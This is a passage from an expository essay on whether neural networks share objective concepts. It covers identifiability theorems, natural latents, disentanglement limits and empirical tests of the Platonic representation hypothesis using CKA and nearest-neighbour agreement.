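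In feature splitting, the analyst's choice of dictionary size affects whether base64 text gets one entry or three. But the network may still treat base64 differently from other text, and base64 digits differently from base64 letters, whatever the dictionary's size. If so, the analyst chooses which of the network's distinctions to record but doesn't create them. The network then has no definite number of concepts, though there may be definite facts about which inputs it treats alike.

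Individual unstable features depend on the method used to find them, but the regions of activation space they cover may not. Leask and colleagues mention work on GPT-2 in which the activations for the days of the week formed a cycle. One autoencoder might describe the cycle with an axis through Monday and another with an axis through Tuesday, and neither axis would be more truly part of the network than the other.

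Comparisons between different models support this distinction between single features and the structure they describe. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether dictionaries let researchers translate one model's activation vectors into another's, and whether the dictionary entries match one to one. They found that training for either property doesn't reliably produce the other. In the coloured shapes example, a dictionary with six entries and a dictionary with nine can both describe a blue square, so translation between them is possible, but "blue square" in the larger one matches no single entry in the smaller.

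Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) report in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that sparse features are often more similar across models than the original activation vectors are. They suggest that models share a structure of objects and their attributes, such as which things are blue and which are square. Their measures compare which inputs count as similar in each model, so two models can agree even if some features in one dictionary have no match in the other. The result is therefore stronger evidence for shared structure than for a shared list of concepts.

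Testing whether a feature is unified makes most sense for features that recur when the method changes. For other features, the result can depend on the run. With one random seed, the method finds a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, which seems unified enough. With another seed on the same network, the closest match is a feature for stray characters inside longer words.

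## Whether systems that predict alike must share concepts

Two networks can give the same answers and still work differently inside, so a better method of inspection would not remove every difference between networks. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) credits Quine with popularizing a general version of this problem in 1975. Two models of the world can agree on every testable prediction but have nothing in common in how they reach those predictions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which model to accept.

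People nevertheless seem to agree on many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit countless possible meanings, so babies must have narrowed down the meanings before hearing the word. If a system's predictions don't constrain its internals at all, this agreement is either unexplained or comes from the make-up that people share. Mathematicians study this constraint as identifiability, the extent to which observable data determine a model's internal variables.

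### The same scores from different numbers

Many networks choose an answer in their last step by comparing two vectors. One of them, $f(x)$, represents the input $x$, and the other, $g(y)$, represents a possible answer $y$. The network multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

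Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the text so far as $x$ and the next token as $y$. Ordinary image classifiers have it too, with a picture as $x$ and a label as $y$.

Suppose $f(x)$ is (1, 2) and $g(y)$ is (3, 1). The score is $1\times3 + 2\times1 = 5$. Now double the first number in $f(x)$ and halve the second, which gives (2, 1), and do the opposite to $g(y)$, which gives (1.5, 2). The score is $2\times1.5 + 1\times2$, which is still 5. If we make the same change for every input and every answer, all the scores and probabilities stay the same, so nobody could tell the changed network from the original by their outputs.

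Systems that make the same predictions can still differ internally in which inputs they represent as similar. If we double $h_1$ in the toy network for animals and halve its weight in the next step, the predictions stay the same, but the representations of animals that differ in $h_1$ move further apart.

| | Original network | Network with $h_1$ doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Bat | (4, 4) | (8, 4) |
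| Sparrow | (1, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Distance from bat to cat | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance from bat to sparrow | 3 | 6 |

The bat's nearest neighbour has changed from the sparrow to the cat, although the system still gives the same answers. Distances between activation vectors are therefore relative to the system, and so are angles, including the small angles between the vectors for words with similar meanings.

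The change preserves other facts. The line that separated the mammals from the sparrow moves from $h_1 = 2$ to $h_1 = 4$ but still separates the same animals. A point that lay between two others still lies between them, so a convex region stays convex. Gärdenfors's test for natural concepts therefore gives the same result in both networks, whereas a test based on distance from a prototype might not.

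Doubling one number is an example of an invertible linear map, which can stretch, rotate or slant a space but can't bend it or flatten it. For any such map $A$, we can apply $A$ to the inputs' vectors and a matching map to the answers' vectors, and every score stays the same:

$$(A f)\cdot(A^{-\top} g) = f\cdot g.$$

Two networks that give the same answers can always differ at least this much. It is harder to say whether they could differ more drastically, with one network's space a bent version of the other's.

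### What exactly equal predictions settle

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, they could not. Take two networks that give the same probabilities, one with vectors $f$ and $g$ and the other with vectors $f^*$ and $g^*$. For any input $x$, both give the same odds on one answer $a$ against another answer $b$. The denominators in the formula for the probabilities cancel when we divide one probability by the other, and taking logarithms leaves

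$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g^*(a)-g^*(b)\big)\cdot f^*(x).$$

Each side measures how far the input's vector extends in one direction. If the vectors have $M$ numbers, then $M$ measurements in independent directions are enough to locate a point exactly. So we collect $M$ pairs of answers, put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L^*$, and solve for $f(x)$:

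$$L^{\top} f(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = (L^* L^{-1})^{\top} f^*(x).$$

The matrices depend on the answers but not on $x$, so a single linear map turns every vector in one network into the corresponding vector in the other.

The diversity condition requires the answers' vectors to point in enough different directions. If the vectors have $M$ dimensions, there must be $M$ independent differences between them, so the network needs at least $M+1$ possible answers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has plenty, because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is much larger than the number of dimensions. A classifier that only sorts cats from dogs fails the condition if its vectors have two or more dimensions. Its two answers give only one difference, so an input's vector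 could move along a line without changing the odds.

The theorem covers only the vectors that a network uses in its last step, so earlier layers could differ more between networks. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that a linear map related the models' last layers more closely than three earlier layers. But the theorem assumes identical predictions, which these models don't make, so the comparison illustrates the theorem without testing it.

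### Linear properties that hold in all or none

Networks often have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and some fail the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to these cases by separating the part of each vector that can affect the predictions from the part that can't. Two models of this form make the same predictions exactly when suitable linear maps connect the parts that can affect them. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Two models that make the same predictions also have the same number of dimensions that matter, however many they have in total.

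This result makes it possible to ask which concepts all models with the same predictions must share. For example, we can give a language model a text $s$, such as "All roads lead to Rome", followed by the question $q$, "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear probe on the vector for the text alone could reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after reading the question as well:

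$$\text{softmax}\big(W f(s) + b\big)_i = p\big(y_i \mid s \text{ followed by } q\big).$$

Here $y_1$ is "yes", $y_2$ is "no", the probabilities cover only these two answers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Marconato and colleagues proved that if models make the same predictions, a property of this kind holds in all of them or in none, provided it involves only the parts of the vectors that matter.

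The reason is that such a property is a fact about the model's answers. Under this condition, a linear probe on $f(s)$ amounts to a weighted sum of the log odds that the model gives to possible next tokens after $s$. The probe works if the log odds of "yes" after the question equal this sum plus a constant, with the same weights and constant for every $s$. Anyone could in principle check that from the answers alone, so two models that always answer alike can't differ on whether such a probe exists. The direction that stands for "written in English" has different coordinates in different models, but its existence doesn't depend on the model's internals.

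Marconato and colleagues treat parallel directions in a similar way. Researchers have often found that the step from "easy" to "easiest" in a model's space runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part of the space that matters, the two steps are parallel exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}$$

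for every text $s$, with the same non-zero number $\beta$ each time. Nothing in this equation requires the words to mean anything. Four strings of random characters could satisfy it too. Parallel steps are evidence of a symmetry in what the model predicts, and with real words the symmetry probably reflects how people write.

Trained models are tidier than the theorem requires. Parallel steps often appear in plots of the complete vectors, including the parts that could be scrambled without changing any prediction. Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations. The designers may have chosen a number of dimensions at which every part of the vector affects predictions, or the training algorithm or the architecture may favour tidy solutions. If training is the explanation, even a pattern found in every network built so far could come from how people build networks rather than from the text.

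### Nearly equal predictions

In practice no two trained networks make exactly the same predictions, so the theorems would be more useful if nearly equal predictions implied nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they don't, on the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

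averaged over the inputs. It is zero if the predictions are identical.

For example, two networks could classify pictures as cats, dogs, trucks or ships, and represent each picture and each label as a vector of two numbers. In one network, the vectors for "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship" point north, east, south and west respectively. In the other, "dog" and "truck" are swapped. In both, each label's vector has length 10, and each picture's vector has length 1 and points the same way as the vector for its correct label.

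| Label | Score for a cat picture, original order | Score for a cat picture, dog and truck exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 10 |
| Dog | 0 | −10 |
| Truck | −10 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give "cat" a probability of over 99.99 per cent. Of the remaining probability, the original network gives "dog" about 22,000 times as much as "truck", and the altered network reverses that ratio. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and cats and trucks lie in opposite directions in the original network but at right angles in the altered one.

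Lengthening the label vectors makes two networks' predictions more alike without moving the picture vectors. Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of networks this way. When they increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence between the networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for spaces that a linear map connects, never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both score arbitrarily close to perfect even if one places cats closer to dogs and the other places them closer to trucks.

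Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two networks performed almost equally well on new pictures, but their predictions diverged by about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment is good evidence that equal performance doesn't determine a network's internals, but it doesn't test what happens when predictions nearly coincide. The networks also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, so each category could have only a couple of close neighbours. With nine dimensions, all ten could be equally far apart, and exchanging two of them would be a reflection, which is a linear map.

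Nielsen and colleagues also devised a stricter measure of the distance between predictions. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so a disagreement about two very unlikely answers counts heavily. If this distance is $\epsilon$ and the vectors have $M$ dimensions, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. This limit is informative only when it is below 1, which requires extremely close agreement. With two dimensions, $\epsilon$ has to be below 0.25, and for the pair of image classifiers it was about 1.55. With 768 dimensions, it would have to be below about 0.0007.

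The similarities a network has learned can thus show up mainly in the relative probabilities it assigns to mistakes it hardly ever makes. Two systems that agree on every likely answer may seem to share concepts even if they don't, and the difference might matter only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

These theorems compare networks' representations with each other, not with the variables that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) treats the two comparisons separately. Two learned representations may be linear maps of each other, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, even if neither is a simple transformation of those variables.

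Some researchers hoped that a network could find those variables from unlabelled data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor in the world, such as the size of an object, changes only one number in the representation.

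Suppose a program draws squares that vary in size and brightness. It chooses the two independently, and each follows the same bell curve around its average. We can define two other quantities,

$$u = \frac{\text{size}+\text{brightness}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{size}-\text{brightness}}{\sqrt2},$$

with size and brightness measured from their averages. It turns out that $u$ and $v$ are also independent and also follow that bell curve. A program that chose $u$ and $v$ at random and then worked out the size and brightness would produce exactly the same pictures equally often. No learner that sees only the pictures can tell which program made them. The case resembles green and grue, because each pair is simple in its own terms and looks like a mixture in terms of the other.

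Locatello and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with smooth enough distributions, whether or not they follow bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new one depends on all the old ones and the data look the same. A learner therefore needs a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that preference must be right for the data. The team then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

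They add that the task isn't hopeless in practice, since real data may have a structure that a learner with a suitable preference can exploit. For example, an older result in statistics shows that independent component analysis can recover independent factors if they combine linearly and don't follow bell curves. But the assumption that the factors meet these conditions has to come from somewhere other than the unlabelled data.

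Training a network to predict labels would not always remove the ambiguity. Replacing size and brightness with $u$ and $v$ is an invertible linear map, the kind of change that can leave predictions the same in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. A linear probe could find size in either version, but the predictions don't determine whether size is one of the network's basic variables or a mixture of two others.

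### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell set a weaker goal than finding the true variables. They ask which of an agent's concepts any other agent with the same predictions could express. In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with a latent (a hidden variable), and their latents may be quite different.

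The latent of each agent has to account for all the dependence between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Once someone knows the value of the latent $\Lambda$, learning about one part tells them nothing more about the other. A separate condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the latent:

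$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

For example, suppose the two parts are two pages of a book written entirely in English or entirely in French. The language is redundant, because a reader can identify it from either page. But it isn't a mediator. If one page is about tigers, the other probably is too, and the book's language doesn't explain this. A mediator would have to include the subject, the author's style and anything else that makes one page informative about the other.

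The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose some value of Bob's mediator left open whether the book was in French or English. The two pages are independent given that value, so one page could be in French and the other in English, which never happens in these books. Every value of Bob's mediator must therefore determine the language, even if Bob has never thought about languages.

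If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob chooses as his latent determines it. In that sense, her concept is certain to translate into his terms. Only a natural latent guarantees this, because Bob can always use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. Either page counts as a mediator, since once the whole of one page is known, the other cannot help predict anything more about it. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent already meets the mediation condition, so meeting this one too makes it natural.

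If both agents have natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the two latents carry the same information under different names.

### The coin

Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the theorem still holds with small errors. In an example that Wentworth and Lorell work out in full, Carol has a coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which here is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

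The bias is an exact mediator, since the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because Carol can calculate it exactly from the first batch and can usually infer it correctly from the second. After seeing only the second batch, she would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about it, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

A rough calculation gives about the same figure. In 1,000 flips, the proportion of heads is typically within about 0.03 of the true bias. The median is therefore substantially uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5, which covers 6 per cent of the possible values. In those cases the uncertainty is nearly one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

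The general theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy. Here that gives

$$0 + 2\times0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

as the most uncertainty about the median that could remain for someone who knows the bias. Treating the two batches separately brings this limit down to about 0.058. Any other exact mediator that Bob used would have to determine the median about as well.

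The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Batches with 510 and 900 heads have the same median, but they lead to very different expectations about the next batch.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on how the agents divide up the world. Suppose Carol's two parts are single flips of the same coin instead of batches of 1,000. If all biases are equally likely, the two flips agree two-thirds of the time, so they are correlated. But all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so any variable that each flip alone could determine must have the same value in all four cases. Such a variable is a constant and can't explain the correlation. These two parts therefore have no exact natural latent.

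Exact natural latents exist only if some quantity always comes out the same when computed from either part, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell say this condition doesn't always hold, even approximately. The theorem also doesn't cover agents who divide the world differently or make different predictions about the same parts.

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that concepts can be translated, not that they are shared. If Bob uses the whole of page one as his latent, someone could work out the language from it, but Bob need not group French books together for any purpose. Wentworth and Lorell offer a reason to think that real systems would use the natural latent itself. It is the smallest mediator, in that every other mediator contains at least as much information, so a system with limited room to carry information from one part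 of the world to another should tend to use it. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it.

Natural latents also don't fully determine which concepts a system uses. Any one-to-one recoding of a natural latent is another natural latent, so the conditions give no reason to prefer size and brightness to $u$ and $v$. They also don't draw boundaries within a variable. If the temperature of a room is a natural latent, "hot" is only a range of its values, and the theorem gives no reason to start that range at 25 degrees rather than 30. A concept in the thin sense is a way of grouping things, so many different concepts are compatible with the same natural latent.

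### Temperature and the observer's choices

Wentworth and Lorell's clearest physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Two chunks of the gas, some distance apart, each contain a great many molecules, so either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. This makes the temperature nearly redundant. Collisions scramble the details of how the molecules move, so the two chunks should be nearly independent given the temperature. Temperature is then an approximate natural latent, and any agent who predicts the chunks equally well and can explain the connection between them can work out the temperature.

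This example faces a well-known difficulty in the philosophy of physics. To get from molecules to large-scale quantities, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to group them into cells before counting. The laws of motion don't determine how to do this grouping, which is called coarse-graining. Observers with different instruments or interests could do it differently and arrive at different large-scale variables. Even the growth of entropy seems to depend on coarse-graining, because the entropy of the exact microscopic description never changes. If temperature comes from a choice of this kind, then the best example of a natural latent is relative to an observer.

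The size of the cells does not affect temperature. Entropy increases with the logarithm of the count, so halving the volume of every cell doubles each count and raises the entropy of every state by the same amount. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, which stays the same when every state's entropy rises equally.

Observers could also choose stranger variables, but the two conditions rule some of them out. For example, someone might describe each chunk of gas by whether it contains an odd or an even number of molecules. This coarse-graining is well defined, but knowing the answer for one chunk doesn't help predict the answer for another, so the variable isn't redundant. Observers can propose any variable, but whether it meets the conditions for a given pair of chunks depends on how the gas behaves.

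Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example involving time. If a process nearly conserves one part of a system's state and scrambles the rest, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state much later. In a sealed, insulated container, energy is conserved and collisions scramble almost everything else, whatever an observer is interested in.

Another version of the objection is that no single microscopic property corresponds to temperature. In a gas, temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. The definition of redundancy allows for this because $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be different functions. In a hot oven that has reached a steady state, one could calculate the temperature from the air with one function and from the radiation with another, and get the same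 result.

The observer still matters in two ways. First, the chunks have to be large, because one molecule's speed is poor evidence of the temperature, just as one flip is poor evidence of a coin's bias. This restriction is mild, since a huge range of chunk sizes will work. Second, and more seriously, mediation is a claim about probabilities, which depend on what an agent knows. An agent who knew the exact position and speed of every molecule would not share Alice's predictions, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. It could calculate the temperature, but this wouldn't improve its predictions about the chunks, because it would have no uncertainty about them.

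## Whether independently trained systems agree, and what their agreement shows

The theorems about prediction apply to systems that predict the same things equally well. Real networks rarely do, and one may process photographs while another processes text. They could still treat the same things as alike, and experiments can measure how closely they agree. Agreement would make their concepts objective in the sense that independent learners share them. Concluding that the concepts also correspond to something outside the learners and their data would require further argument.

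### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and training objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to the photographs or sentences in a network's training data, and the world outside the cave corresponds to the events that produced them.

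Huh and colleagues describe an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. They also hypothesize that what the networks share reflects the reality behind the data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. But a shared preference for simplicity could make networks agree even where the data don't settle which concept to use, as with green and grue. That agreement would come from how people build networks.

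### Convergence on what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also derive a result for one kind of learner in an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A contrastive learner receives two observations, $a$ and $b$, and judges whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. Among unrelated pairs, this combination has the probability $P(a)P(b)$. Among pairs that occurred close together, it has some other probability, $P(a,b)$. The ratio of the two determines the odds that $a$ and $b$ occurred together, and its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

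$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

For example, if $a$ and $b$ each make up 10 per cent of all observations, the combination makes up 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. If the combination makes up 4 per cent of the pairs that occur close together, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. The PMI is zero when things occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often.

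The learner scores a pair by multiplying the activation vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. It judges best when this score follows the log odds, so with enough data, and under mild conditions on the world, training leads to

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. Two things are similar for this learner to the extent that they occur together more often than chance predicts.

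Suppose one such learner sees images and another reads sentences. If every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, then two sentences occur together as often as the corresponding images do. The PMI is therefore the same for a pair of events, their images and their sentences, so both learners arrive at the same similarities without seeing each other's data.

Huh and colleagues present this as only one candidate for what networks converge on, and they acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption fails for real data. An image could hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and a short caption can fit many different photographs.

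The result also depends on which events are in the learner's data. A learner trained mostly on photographs from zoos will place penguins near railings, while one trained on photographs from Antarctica will place them near ice. Designers also choose the time window within which events count as occurring together. Sowing and harvest hardly ever occur within the same minute, but they regularly occur within the same year. The derivation explains why learners with the same sample and window would agree, but it gives no reason to think that the sample or the window is the right one.

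### Two measures of agreement

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking whether they treat the same pairs as similar. The result can depend heavily on the measure. In this example, two networks each represent six items, using a single number for each item.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
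| Network 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With $n$ items, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_1(i)$ and $N_2(i)$ are the sets of neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks. With $k=1$, the score in the example is 1, the maximum. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both networks, the car's is the van, and the apple's is the pear.

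Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. Its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold each network's activation vectors, one row per item, after subtracting the average row, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each network gives each item only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of numbers. In the example, CKA is only about 0.26 because the vehicles lie between the animals and the fruit in one network, while the animals are in the middle in the other.

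The measures can also differ in the opposite direction. When we doubled $h_1$ in the toy network for animals, only the cat kept its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score between the two versions is one-third, but their CKA is about 0.84.

### Agreement between images and text

Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score to compare 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and data. Models that did well on more of a standard set of tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were. To compare vision with language, they gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether neighbouring photographs had neighbouring captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models.

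The scores rose only to about 0.16. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the models agreed more than chance would produce, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from a perfect score is noise or a major difference between the models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger networks can score higher without agreeing more. One comes from the networks' width, the number of entries in their vectors. When the vectors are long and the items few, even random vectors have a CKA well above zero. Two unrelated networks of width $d$ compared on $n$ items would have a CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is about 0.5 when $d$ and $n$ are both 1,024. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem, because chance agreement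 is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width.

The other problem is that deeper networks are likely to get higher scores by luck. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score.

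To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions at random and repeat the entire search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they can estimate a threshold $\tau$ that scores exceed by chance only 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but about 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

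Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned photographs. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found no such agreement on the distances, even between close neighbours. They say their view refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refutes it, because networks with the same overall geometry would also share neighbours.

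*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only neighbourhoods converge. It reports agreement on relations that span the whole set of items, but this agreement becomes much weaker as the measure requires distances to match more closely. The two papers disagree about whether agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods, but both find stronger agreement on relations between items than on exact distances.

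Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. They suppose that each thing has a short list of attributes, the same for every network, but that each network gives the attributes its own directions and weights. Two things that share many attributes will then be close in every good network. Distances between other things depend more on the weights and on accidental overlaps between directions, so they can differ from one network to another.

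### From a thousand items to millions

The neighbour score also has a weakness, because in a small collection an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 photographs, the closest match to a particular sports car might be a picture of some other kind of vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million items. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour.

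The harder test doesn't fully explain the fall. In collections of up to a million items, two language models of different sizes still agreed on the nearest neighbour about 60 per cent of the time, and two related vision models agreed 35 to 45 per cent of the time. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the number of neighbours stayed at 1 per cent of the collection, or 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million.

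Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad groups but much less on which things within a group are most alike. Koepke and colleagues say this also explains the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found, since ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 items.

A defender of convergence can point out that even 0.008 is far above chance, because two random sets of ten items from 15 million would almost never overlap. Koepke and colleagues accept this but reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The scores are evidence of partial agreement, but they don't show that the models are approaching complete agreement.

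Another possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions raised agreement, and suggested that the information two models' inputs share limits how far the models can agree. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words, measuring whether two models rank pairs of pictures in the same order of similarity. Agreement rose with longer descriptions at first, but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models was then only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Vision models agreed with one another on the finer distinctions, and so did language models, but the two kinds of model drew them differently.

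Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models scored higher than older ones, but their agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. On tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. The researchers tried four sizes of DINOv2 but didn't improve vision and language models together, so improving both might still increase agreement.

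They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist von Uexküll's word for perceptual worlds. A tick senses warmth and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap only in part. If the comparison is right, models trained on different kinds of data share broad groups such as cars and dogs, but many finer similarities depend on whether a model learned from pictures or from text.

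### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

All these scores require a list of which caption belongs to which photograph. Other methods match two spaces without such a list by comparing the distances between points in each. In the toy network, the bat and the sparrow are 3 units apart, the cat and the bat about 3.2, and the cat and the sparrow about 3.6. If a second network had the same distances but no labels, we could still identify the animals. The two closest points must be the bat and the sparrow, so the third is the cat, and whichever of the first two is further from the cat is the sparrow.

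Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe vec2vec, a method Jha and colleagues published in 2025 for translating one text model's vectors into another's. It learns to convert vectors into a common space and from there into the second model's space. It needs no matched pairs of vectors, no original texts and no access to the model that produced the vectors. The cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the correct ones reached about 0.92, and the translations kept enough information for the researchers to reconstruct part of the text.

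This is good evidence that text models organise texts in similar ways, although a high cosine can mislead if most vectors in a space point in roughly the same direction. It is weaker evidence about the world, because all the models learned from human writing, and probably from much of the same writing.

Matching pictures with words in this way is harder. In a study by Schnaus and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp also describe, a method that used no matching pairs sorted 51 per cent of small photographs correctly into ten categories, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The categories were as different as trucks and horses, so the study tested only the broad kind of agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

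### Human data as a common cause

When learners agree without copying each other, their agreement probably has a common cause. That cause could be the world, or it could be the people who wrote the texts, took the photographs and chose which ones to use for training.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure, but take no position on whether it is growing or accurate. They reject the claim that it represents reality at the most fundamental level, and explain the structure through human experience. Some things occur together in the world, so people experience them together, and then write about and photograph them together. Networks learn the resulting patterns from text and from images.

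This explanation still begins with the world, so it is compatible with much of the Platonic hypothesis. The two differ on how much human experience alters or filters what reaches the networks. If texts and photographs were connected only through human experience, the theorem on natural latents implies that this experience would determine anything a learner could work out both from the texts alone and from the photographs alone. But cameras also record details that nobody noticed, so human experience can't be the whole connection.

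Some shared structure doesn't come from the things the words name. Dragons don't exist, but in an English model the vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster", and a Portuguese model has the same arrangement. Ramidi and Scharp use such cases to argue against the Platonic hypothesis. A defender can answer that stories about dragons are part of reality, and that the networks have learned how the stories go. Huh and colleagues mostly write of an "underlying reality" that generates the data, which could include people and their stories. If so, some of what networks converge on wouldn't exist without people, just as money wouldn't.

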